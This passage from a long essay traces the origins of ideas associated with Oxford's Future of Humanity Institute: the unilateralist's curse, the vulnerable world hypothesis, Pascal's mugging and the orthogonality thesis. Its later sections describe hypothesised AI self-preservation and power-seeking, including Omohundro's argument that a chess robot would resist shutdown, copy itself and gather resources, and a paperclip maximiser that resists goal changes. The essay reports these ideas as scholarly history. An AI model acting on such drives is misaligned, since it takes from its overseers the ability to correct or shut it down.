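The second reply creates a difficulty for the principle itself. The draft acknowledges that removing the curse will make things worse if people are still too deferential. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that people may already conform enough by instinct to offset the curse, so that a deliberate effort would overcorrect. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the balance varies, and that modern science, which rewards being original and first, may have little bias against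 acting alone. This is plausible for science but much less so for an army or a government department.

Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, worked in such a place. In an imagined vote, most people with the necessary security clearance would presumably have opposed the leak. "The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that he could have imagined a wider electorate that included the public. That would justify Ellsberg's leak, but it would also let any determined leaker choose voters who agree with him. The draft raises a related worry, which the journal version drops, that the principle mainly helps already powerful groups hold together. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would rather see fall apart.

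The curse also works in reverse when every agent has a veto. The paper illustrates this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld will release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and a single giantess refuses. If five agents must all approve an initiative worth +1, they block it 58% of the time, which reverses the figures from the worked example. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have a veto, though the paper concedes that some vetoes reflect national interests and not honest mistakes about the common good. The principle of conformity tells veto-holders to use their veto less readily, so it is not a general argument for caution, and people who quote it only against action leave out half of it. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in a revised draft of their paper, also discussed organizations that decide by veto.

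In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument and asked where it matters. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the stratosphere, but he thought it very unlikely to do so against the wishes of the rest of the world, because international negotiation already forces countries to compare their estimates. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since later stages of testing exist to catch them. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and the economy benefits even though most of them fail. He concluded that the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three.

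His reply narrows the claim without refuting it and shifts the emphasis from private restraint to institutions. Sandberg came to a similar view, writing in 2024 that the answer is to adopt the principle or, "preferably", to build institutions that can coordinate people's actions. Bostrom had already applied this idea to the whole world in 2019.

### How strong is the institute's claim?

The unilateralist's curse owes more to FHI as a place than any earlier concept does. The working paper's listing gives FHI affiliations for Bostrom and all his co-authors, James Martin's school helped to pay for the work, and Armstrong wrote the addendum and a published reply. The advice about adjusting one's own estimate builds on work about whether rational people can disagree, some of it by Robin Hanson, a research associate of the institute. The author order changed between the draft and the journal version,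 where it is alphabetical, and it doesn't show who had the idea.

The 2016 paper contributed a name, a moral interpretation and a set of remedies for people outside any organization. The calculation did not depend on the institute, since economists had published the two-agent case thirty years earlier. Others were also getting close to the idea in the same years. In 2012 the economist Martin Weitzman described the "free driver" problem in geoengineering, in which the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everybody, and he proposed a voting rule for it. His result is related but different, because his countries differ in what they want, whereas the agents in the 2016 paper differ only in their mistakes.

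Without the institute, Bostrom might have written something similar, since he was already worried in 2002 about scientists publishing dangerous work. But Sandberg would probably not have been in Oxford to write it with him, and Bostrom, as a lecturer, would have had to fit it around his teaching and other projects. Without Bostrom, Douglas could plausibly have written it, since he and Julian Savulescu had written about the ethics of dangerous knowledge in biology in 2010. Somebody would probably have applied the winner's curse to risky research within five or ten years, as gene editing and the open release of AI models made the problem harder to ignore.

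This is therefore the strongest case so far for crediting the institute with a worked-out treatment, but a weak one for crediting it with the underlying idea. The name has caught on mainly among effective altruists. The EA Forum has a topic page on it which, like the paper, recommends group decisions, deliberation and deference. Without the paper, those readers would have had to find the argument in an article about the architecture of firms.

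## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The unilateralist's curse does damage even when everybody means well. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in *Global Policy*, Bostrom went on to ask what happens if a technology puts mass destruction within reach of people who mean harm, or gives ordinary people and governments strong reasons to cause it.

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mix of good and bad). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thought this was luck, since nobody had been especially careful. People also cannot put a drawn ball back.

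In his main example, Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed an atomic bomb to be made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, instead of several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Leo Szilard would have spread the secret by telling other physicists why they should stop publishing, but few would have listened if he had not given the reason. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess why. It could have banned glass, but it could not have collected every shard. In Bostrom's optimistic version of what follows, attackers destroy many cities, the survivors live without electricity or glass, and the police may execute anyone they catch with the materials.

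### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for the present world order, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

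Bostrom defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. He also mentioned a stricter version of the hypothesis that requires an existential catastrophe. But he wanted to know what would justify drastic changes to the world order, and he thought a catastrophe much smaller than extinction would.

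He distinguished four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-1, "easy nukes".** Mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual bring it about. A weapon that is harder to make also qualifies if it does enough damage, such as a germ that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release.
- **Type-2a, "safe first strike".** A few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. In the Cold War, submarines that an enemy could not find meant that neither superpower could safely attack first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, fear alone could have started a nuclear war.
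- **Type-2b, "worse global warming".** Very many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up. Bostrom imagined a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C.
- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden physical danger, and careful people set it off by mistake. In the example, a particle accelerator starts a process that converts the whole planet into strange matter, a hypothetical form of nuclear matter.

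Physicists consider the strangelet disaster extremely unlikely, but Bostrom pointed out that their calculations can be wrong. Before the American Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons. It reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. If the Manhattan Project's physicists had been similarly wrong in calculating that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, the first test in 1945 would have ended life on Earth.

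### From four responses to two

Bostrom considered four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

Bostrom thought that stopping all technological development was unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He thought it more sensible to hold back particular technologies. For example, he advised against work on laser enrichment of uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to make. Society could also develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, but this only helps temporarily if destruction remains easier than defence.

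Changing people's motives would do little to prevent mass destruction if it were easy to cause. Bostrom estimated that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose that the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, that each tenfold step is equally likely, and that a million people are willing to attack. Halving their number to 500,000 still leaves enough attackers in 95% of cases. If the range runs only from one to a thousand and a thousand people are willing, halving their number leaves enough in 90% of cases.

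Better motives would help more where the outcome depends on only a few governments. Bostrom remarked that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

That leaves policing and governance. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, a world of eight billion people has 8,000 of them, and the threat of punishment does not deter them. States would have to catch them while they were still preparing. To show what this might take, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they come in and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He explained in a note that he had chosen the Orwellian name on purpose. He calculated that at $140 per person per year, monitoring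 everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. (At 2019 market exchange rates it would have been nearer 1.2%, so he was presumably adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.)

Domestic surveillance would not prevent a nuclear first strike, because that danger comes from states, and Bostrom noted that surveillance might even make wars between them worse. Preventing a first strike requires an authority that can force states to disarm and inspect them afterwards. Some dangers require both surveillance and such an authority. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone.

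Bostrom claimed only that the two together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities. They are least suited to hidden physical dangers, because by his definition even well-coordinated people would go ahead with the technology, wrongly believing it worth the risk.

He also argued against waiting until a black ball appears. States have had decades to remove the threat of nuclear war, and have instead spent over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms. A biological discovery could be misused within hours or days of its publication, too soon for states to build a surveillance system. They could build one in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he admitted this would create a tool for "turnkey totalitarianism". As a partial safeguard he suggested "structured transparency", one of the twelve concepts on Sandberg's list. Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could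 operate, and officials would see only the information they needed.

Bostrom called it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He wrote that the more likely it is to be true, the stronger the reason to want more policing and global governance. He mostly did not discuss the arguments against these changes, because people already knew them, and he did not judge whether the changes would be good overall.

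### Earlier versions

The idea that a new weapon will bring ruin unless the world order changes is as old as the atomic bomb. In November 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that he pictured St Paul's and the British Museum as heaps of rubble. He thought this a real probability "unless the world will agree to find a way of abolishing war". The EA Forum's entry *vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes the speech as arguably an early expression of the idea. Russell was thinking of wars between states, so his version covers something like the safe first strike but not the lone attacker.

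Bill Joy added the lone attacker in his 2000 article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would not require large facilities or rare materials, so small groups could cause enormous harm with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He proposed "relinquishment", giving up research that was too dangerous, and recognized that checking compliance would conflict with privacy.

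Bostrom discussed these matters with Joy but proposed a different remedy. In section 9.3 of his 2002 paper on existential risk, he imagined that a laboratory had just built an assembler, a machine that can make almost anything atom by atom. In this scenario, designs for nanorobots that could destroy the biosphere are already on the internet, and defences will take much longer to develop. He predicted that the technology would spread to hostile states, then hate groups, and perhaps eventually "lone psychopaths", one of whom would sooner or later use it. He argued that responsible countries should therefore restrict assemblers, monitor their use until defences are ready, and press other countries to join. If persuasion failed, they should use force, even against a state that had attacked nobody, though perhaps with compensation for its people. He wrote that they could not wait for a demonstration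 of the danger, because the demonstration might itself end humanity.

The next section of the 2002 paper comes close to the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom explained there that watertight bans are so difficult because today's world has "lots of autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance", which are two of the three features he listed in 2019. He also recommended developing surveillance technology vigorously. The 2002 paper even has something close to each type of vulnerability:

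| Type of vulnerability in 2019 | Nearest counterpart in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Easy nukes | One malicious person releases nanorobots that destroy the biosphere |
| Safe first strike | Two rivals with nanotechnology each have a strong reason to attack first |
| Worse global warming | Competition gradually eliminates the things people value, because nobody can afford to stop competing |
| Surprising strangelets | Accelerator experiments create strangelets or a small black hole |

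Martin Rees brought the same fear to a larger public in *Our Final Century* (2003). He worried that a small cult or one embittered person could soon cause a catastrophe with biotechnology, and predicted that by 2020 an act of bioterror or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties in a single event. He may have read Bostrom by then, but he could have found the idea in Joy's article, which was much better known.

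Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed the fear in a joke about computer chips, "Moore's Law for Mad Science". In the version given by Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. There is no reliable date for the joke's first appearance, but people were repeating it online by 2015, and he may well have said it years earlier.

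Yudkowsky (2006) made a more serious version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft dated 31 August for Bostrom and Ćirković's book on global catastrophic risks. He suggested that modern civilization is in an unstable state. He argued that to last a million years, humanity would have to reduce each risk nearly to zero every year, and that institutions run by people as foolish and selfish as those in the history books could not do that. He concluded that the practical alternatives were "becoming smarter or becoming extinct", though he admitted that the logic had holes. Like Bostrom, he thought disaster was the default, but he wanted to escape it by creating greater intelligence, whereas Bostrom in 2019 looked to institutions.

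The 2019 article does not cite Joy, Rees or Yudkowsky, although it has a section on "technological relinquishment", and "relinquishment" was Joy's own word. Bostrom added to this older discussion a hypothesis that defines devastation and the conditions under which it would follow, the four types, and an argument that eliminates the weaker responses. Earlier writers had discussed lone attackers, arms races and shared resources separately. He showed that most of these dangers stem from two gaps in the world order, one within states and one between them.

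### Is the danger growing?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post about the working paper, the economist Robin Hanson acknowledged that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable. But Hanson pointed out that many people in the technology industry were saying that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aeroplanes and computers. He said he had never seen anyone present a data series showing this trend for any of them.

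Bostrom's hypothesis does not depend on a trend, because a single black ball would be enough and might come without warning. But that does not help anyone decide what to do now. Bostrom says that the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, yet he gives no probability, and a trend would be one of the few kinds of evidence for estimating it. Hanson also cited the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. People who plan around an extreme and unlikely scenario may choose institutions that work badly in all the likely ones.

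### Tyranny as the greater danger

Most people's first objection is that the safeguards might be worse than the danger. Bostrom acknowledged that universal surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, make people afraid to be different, and help an intolerant majority impose its views. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there would be no other country left to show that things could be better. Tighter policing might also make some people angry enough to join the apocalyptic residual.

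Bostrom's own earlier work strengthens the objection. The 2002 paper includes a repressive world government, kept stable by advanced surveillance, among the existential risks. The death of 15% of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could recover. Anyone who follows maxipok should therefore not accept much risk of permanent tyranny to prevent such a loss. To justify that risk, they would need the stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the black ball causes an existential catastrophe, and it is doubtful that even easy nukes would do that.

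Bostrom's best reply is that if some government is going to build total surveillance anyway, in a panic after losing a city, a careful system designed in calmer times might make tyranny less likely. This is possible, but it assumes that the careful system would stay in careful hands and would not encourage worse imitations elsewhere. Bostrom raises both problems in a note. His more modest proposals avoid most of the danger. They include background checks in some laboratories, DNA synthesis by a few closely monitored suppliers, and better detection of disease outbreaks. He warns, however, that they protect against only some black balls.

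### Fragile worlds and doubts about the urn

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, proposed a "fragile world hypothesis" in the journal *Futures* in 2020. He argued that technological progress may inevitably make civilization more complex and interdependent, until a failure in one system brings down the others. Each company saves a little money by keeping no spare stock or capacity, but together they remove the slack that would let everyone survive a shock. Such a collapse would require neither a black-ball invention nor anyone intending harm.

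Manheim presented this as a kind of vulnerable world, and it resembles the type in which many small harms add up. The remedy is different, because mass surveillance would not detect a brittle supply chain. Spare capacity, local production and systems that fail separately would help more, and none of them requires surveillance. Some would need rules, though, because a company that keeps expensive reserves loses business to one that does not.

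The urn metaphor is also questionable because it suggests that every technology has a fixed colour, when whether an invention is devastating depends on what people already have. A virus that would be a black ball without vaccines may be grey with them. Bostrom made a similar point when he wrote that vulnerabilities can open and close, and he suggested improvements to the metaphor. The balls might have textures that hint at their colour, or elastic bands that pull others out with them, and many people might be reaching in at once. With these changes, the metaphor conveys little more than that inventions depend on one another and sometimes surprise people.

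The hypothesis's main weakness is that it doesn't indicate how many black balls there are. Humanity has drawn many balls without a black one, which is some evidence that black balls are rare. In 2002 Bostrom warned against reasoning this way about extinction, because nobody would be left to notice that it had failed. That warning applies much less to the threshold he chose in 2019, since 85% of humanity could survive a devastation and remember it. The better reply is that past draws may be a poor guide, because modern biology gives individuals abilities that no earlier technology did.

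In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. The challenges they list include highly destructive technologies and new ways for a few people to seize power. Bostrom's remedy would reduce the first danger at the risk of increasing the second. Faster progress would strengthen his argument about timing, because international agreements would still take as long to reach.

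Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for a different response in 2023 and again in January 2025. He wants inventors to favour technologies that help people defend themselves without a central authority, such as air filtration, quick vaccines and secure software. Bostrom also supports protective technology, including air filters, but doubts it is enough. They disagree about whether defence can keep up, which may depend on the threat. Filters could help a great deal against germs, but little would help against nuclear bombs.

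### Yale or Oxford?

Bostrom would very likely have had the idea without the institute. He had written down its main argument at Yale by 2002, including the lone attacker, the need for monitoring and the use of force against states that refuse. The institute contributed to the details. Bostrom used information hazards and the unilateralist's curse to explain why Szilard's secret would get out, and his discussion of laboratories relied on the 2019 paper about biotechnology by Lewis and other FHI researchers. He thanked more than thirty people in the acknowledgements, including Armstrong, Drexler, Lewis, Ord and Sandberg. A European Research Council grant paid for some of the work. In an ordinary teaching post he might have written a shorter article, perhaps some years later, with fewer types of vulnerability and less on policy.

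The paper could also have found readers without the institute. Bostrom put the draft on his personal website, and a LessWrong user soon posted a summary, *the vulnerable world hypothesis by bostrom*, and invited comments. By May 2019, six months before the journal issue appeared, he had explained black balls in a WIRED interview, *Technology That Could End Humanity* (2019).

Without Bostrom's work, the fear of small groups with terrible weapons would have been just as familiar, thanks to Joy and Rees. Russell and many others had already argued that nuclear weapons made some form of world government necessary. The name and the four types would be missing, and probably also the general claim that connects policing with world government. The pandemic of 2020 or AI systems that can help with biology might have prompted someone to make that claim, most likely a biosecurity researcher, who would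 probably have written about germs and not about first strikes or global warming.

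## Two ideas that began outside the institute: Pascal's mugging and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom wrote or co-wrote the main paper on each of the five concepts, so they offer little direct evidence of what his circle would have produced without him. Two other ideas linked to FHI offer better evidence, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never worked at the institute, contributed to both before Bostrom gave them the form that philosophers know. Pascal's mugging is a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous rewards. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

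### The mugger's arithmetic

Pascal's mugging is a problem for expected value, the standard way of comparing risky choices. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The online chapter *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives an example in which one charity saves one life for certain and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives on average, so it has the higher expected value even though it will probably save nobody. Many people can accept that, but they find it harder when the probability shrinks to almost nothing and the possible benefit grows to match.

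In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal, the philosopher who argued for betting on God's existence, in a dark alley. He asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum the next day. At first, raising the offer doesn't help the mugger, because Pascal's trust falls as the promise grows. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would come back with 100 livres, ten times what the wallet holds, but a much lower chance that he would bring 20,000.

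The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Because this probability no longer depends on the size of the promise, the mugger can win the argument by promising enough.

Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and he counts every extra happy day equally. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in exchange for it. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver at 10⁻¹⁶, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. He can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. The mugger could have offset a probability a million times smaller by promising a million times more happy days.

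### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky had posed the problem two years earlier in *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on Overcoming Bias dated 19 October 2007. Instead of making an offer, his mugger threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the victim gives him five dollars. The arrows are mathematical notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than Yudkowsky's number, is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.

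He was mainly worried about an AI that approximated Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favours simple hypotheses. The method halves a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. If the mugger's story takes 10,000 bits, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. But a very short program can produce 3↑↑↑↑3, and dividing that number by 10³⁰¹⁰ hardly changes it. The number of lives at stake can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks, and an AI that trusted the calculation would prioritize the threat over everything on Earth.

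Yudkowsky also explained why this problem can't be dismissed with the usual reply to Pascal's original wager, which is that there are endless possible gods, some of whom would punish what others reward, so the infinite rewards cancel out. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly, and any slight mismatch, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would settle the AI's decision. He considered giving a lower probability to hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but that would make it likely that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation. He said he had discussed a variant with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006. He had no solution, and he offered the problem to any analytic philosophers reading the blog.

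Two of the people around him made progress quickly. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Robin Hanson proposed in a comment what was later called the leverage penalty. If the fate of N people depends on one person, only about one person in N can be in that position, so anyone who seems to be in it should divide the probability that they are by roughly N. This cancels the mugger's advantage. Yudkowsky objected that the rule could lead someone to dismiss such a story even when the evidence made it probable enough to act on. By the end of the year, de Blanc had written a paper showing that, for a broad class of agents whose utilities have no upper limit, the sums that define expected utility do not converge, so these agents can't compare their options.

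### Who gets the citation?

Bostrom's paper takes up three pages of the philosophy journal *Analysis*. He left out the AI, the programs and the arrows, and specified that Pascal's utility has no upper limit, that he is not averse to risk, and that he values later days no less than earlier ones. He also turned the threat into an offer. According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 forum post, someone facing a threat can decide in advance to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. That policy doesn't let Bostrom's Pascal refuse, because his mugger is offering a trade.

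Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's post on Overcoming Bias in the paper's only footnote. He wrote that people had recently discussed related scenarios informally and that Yudkowsky had named the problem. He also thanked Toby Ord and Rebecca Roache, a research fellow at FHI, for comments. The note is accurate, and Yudkowsky himself had mentioned earlier conversations. But Bostrom credited him only with the name, although his post also contained the argument. In his final report on the institute, Sandberg discusses Pascal's mugging as part of FHI's work on ethics and cites only Bostrom's paper.

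Philosophers who wrote about the mugging mostly started from Bostrom's paper. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009), a reply in the same journal, cites only that paper. It returns to Pascal's remark that he would trust a larger promise less, and notes that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) is a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, with a friend, Arnauld, advising Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility.

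In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour took the structure of the puzzle from Bostrom and the term from Yudkowsky. He wrote that Yudkowsky coined it on LessWrong, but the post is older than that site, which opened in 2009 and later took it over. Balfour's mugger wants a pint of beer and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic. This brings the puzzle uncomfortably close to the argument from astronomical waste, which also multiplies small probabilities by huge numbers of future people. Defenders of that argument can reply that the two probabilities are very different. Ord puts this century's risk at 1 in 6, and the chance that many people working together could lower it noticeably is far higher than 10⁻¹⁶. The reply is weaker for a single donor giving five dollars.

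Philosophers now usually discuss the general problem under other names. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that for any sure benefit and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better. In its main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research that has a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of letting infinitely many happy lives exist in the far future. Wilkinson finds the gamble counterintuitive, but argues that rejecting such gambles has worse implications. For example, it can make the right choice depend on events in ancient Egypt that the donor cannot affect.

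Wilkinson describes Bostrom's dialogue as a compelling argument against fanaticism in cases where only the agent's own interests are at stake. He traces this use of the word "fanaticism" to Bostrom's paper "Infinite Ethics" and to Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral dissertation. His list of earlier opponents of fanaticism omits Yudkowsky but includes the eighteenth-century mathematicians d'Alembert and Buffon, who proposed ignoring very small probabilities.

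Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, start with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks worth accepting because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works less than once in 10²¹ times, and dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unpleasant results. It must be reckless and recommend gambles like the last ticket, be timid and sometimes recommend passing up a vastly larger prize because of a tiny extra risk, or imply that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

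They take the term "recklessness" from Beckstead's dissertation and compare the difficulties with Pascal's wager and the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle about a bet with infinite expected value. This line of work could therefore have developed without the mugging, but less likely without Bostrom, because Beckstead's dissertation is about the overwhelming importance of the far future, the subject of Bostrom's 2003 paper.

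### Clever machines with arbitrary goals

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will", published in *Minds and Machines*. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He claimed that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and have counting grains of sand as its only goal.

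Bostrom answered the obvious objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and want to do it. Even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, he argued, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty such understanding requires. He allowed some exceptions to the thesis, since a very simple mind, for example, cannot hold a very complicated goal.

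The companion claim, instrumental convergence, is that the same means are useful for a wide range of final goals. An agent that wants to make paperclips or calculate the digits of pi will achieve more if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires more matter and energy. Together, the two claims imply that a superintelligent machine need not be kind and could cause harm even while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless.

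Neither claim was new in 2012. In his online document *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky warned readers not to assume that an AI would have human motives such as resentment. In one of the document's scenarios, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. The giant calculator scenario in Bostrom's 2002 paper is nearly the same. Bostrom referred readers to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's document for further analysis, and cited it again for the idea that a "friendly superintelligence" might govern the world.

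He also wrote in 2002 that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could select its goals, so that the future might reflect only the peculiar values of its owners or designers. This assumes that intelligence does not determine goals, but he did not state that as a general principle until "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), where he argued that artificial minds need not share human motives. His example was a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists every attempt to change that goal. He listed *Creating Friendly AI* among his references. Yudkowsky was also using paperclips as an example on the Extropians list in 2003, and it is unclear who did so first.

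Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the first general argument for instrumental convergence in "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 conference paper. He warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. He reasoned from the economic theory of rational agents. A robot built to win at chess can predict that it will win fewer games if somebody turns it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. Bostrom described Omohundro's two papers on the subject as pioneering.

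Yudkowsky meanwhile argued for the other half. In his chapter in the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, he described human minds as a tiny part of the space of possible minds and warned that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because their atoms are useful for something else. That June he added a counting argument in an Overcoming Bias post, "The Design Space of Minds-in-General". If a mind can be specified in a trillion bits, there are up to 2 to the power of a trillion possible minds, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent mind would value kindness, but it does not show how often engineers would build an unkind one, because they do not choose minds at random.

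| Text | Almost any goal is possible | Most goals favour the same means |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky 2001 | Warns against assuming human motives | One case: seizing matter for computing |
| Bostrom 2002 | Implied by his examples | The same case |
| Bostrom 2003 | Stated, with paperclips | One case: protecting the goal |
| Omohundro 2008 | Taken for granted | Argued in general |
| Yudkowsky 2008 | Argued from the range of possible minds | Mentioned briefly |
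| Bostrom 2012 | Named, defined and defended | Named and defined, with exceptions |

The thesis was not obvious even to the people who later promoted it. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, and that the best plan was therefore to build one quickly. He changed his mind around the time he wrote *Creating Friendly AI* and described his error in a series of posts in 2008.

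Bostrom's paper gave critics definite claims to attack, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both claims to a far larger audience. Vincent Müller, who had organized several of FHI's conferences on AI, and Michael Cannon argued in *Ratio* that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, a machine that outwits humanity at everything needs general intelligence, which should include the ability to reflect on its goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at reaching them. Defenders can reply that a machine might reflect on its goals and see no reason to change them, since it would judge the change by the goals it already had. The dispute then depends on whether reflection can produce new motives or only rearrange old ones, which philosophers have debated since Hume.

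### One circle of people

Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not reach these ideas independently. Both were on the Extropians mailing list, as were Sandberg, Hanson and Finney. Walker announced his 2002 symposium there. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute with Sabine and Brian Atkins, whom Bostrom thanked in his 2002 paper.

FHI then gave the same people new places to meet. Hanson started Overcoming Bias with the institute's support. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* reproduces an early list of 21 contributors, including Yudkowsky, Hanson, Finney, Carl Shulman and at least five people from FHI, among them Bostrom, Sandberg and Roache. So when Yudkowsky appealed to analytic philosophers in 2007, several were already writing for the same blog, and Bostrom answered him. Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. FHI sponsored LessWrong when it opened but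 contributed little to it directly. By 2011 Bostrom and Yudkowsky had drafted a joint chapter on the ethics of AI.

Omohundro was outside the mailing list's inner circle but in touch with it. He presented his ideas at the Singularity Institute's 2007 summit, and in his paper he thanked Yudkowsky, Shulman and Drexler, among others. The economic argument was his own, but it is harder to tell whether he would have applied it to the dangers of AI without these people.

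### If either man had worked alone

Yudkowsky did not need Bostrom or FHI to think of Pascal's mugging. He was discussing a variant months before Overcoming Bias existed, and he could have posted it through his own institute or on other mailing lists. But an argument about Turing machines and up-arrows would probably have stayed among programmers for years, while philosophers kept discussing the St Petersburg game and infinite rewards. Eventually some reader of the forums would have published the finite puzzle in a journal, most likely in the 2010s as effective altruism spread through philosophy departments.

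Bostrom might have found Pascal's mugging without Yudkowsky. "Infinite Ethics", which was on his website in draft long before its publication in 2011, already raised the worry that a minute chance of an infinite good would override everything else. Replacing the infinite good with a huge finite reward is a short step, and Bostrom wrote that various people had been discussing related scenarios. However, he did not take that step in print until Yudkowsky had posted the problem, so the post probably prompted his paper on it.

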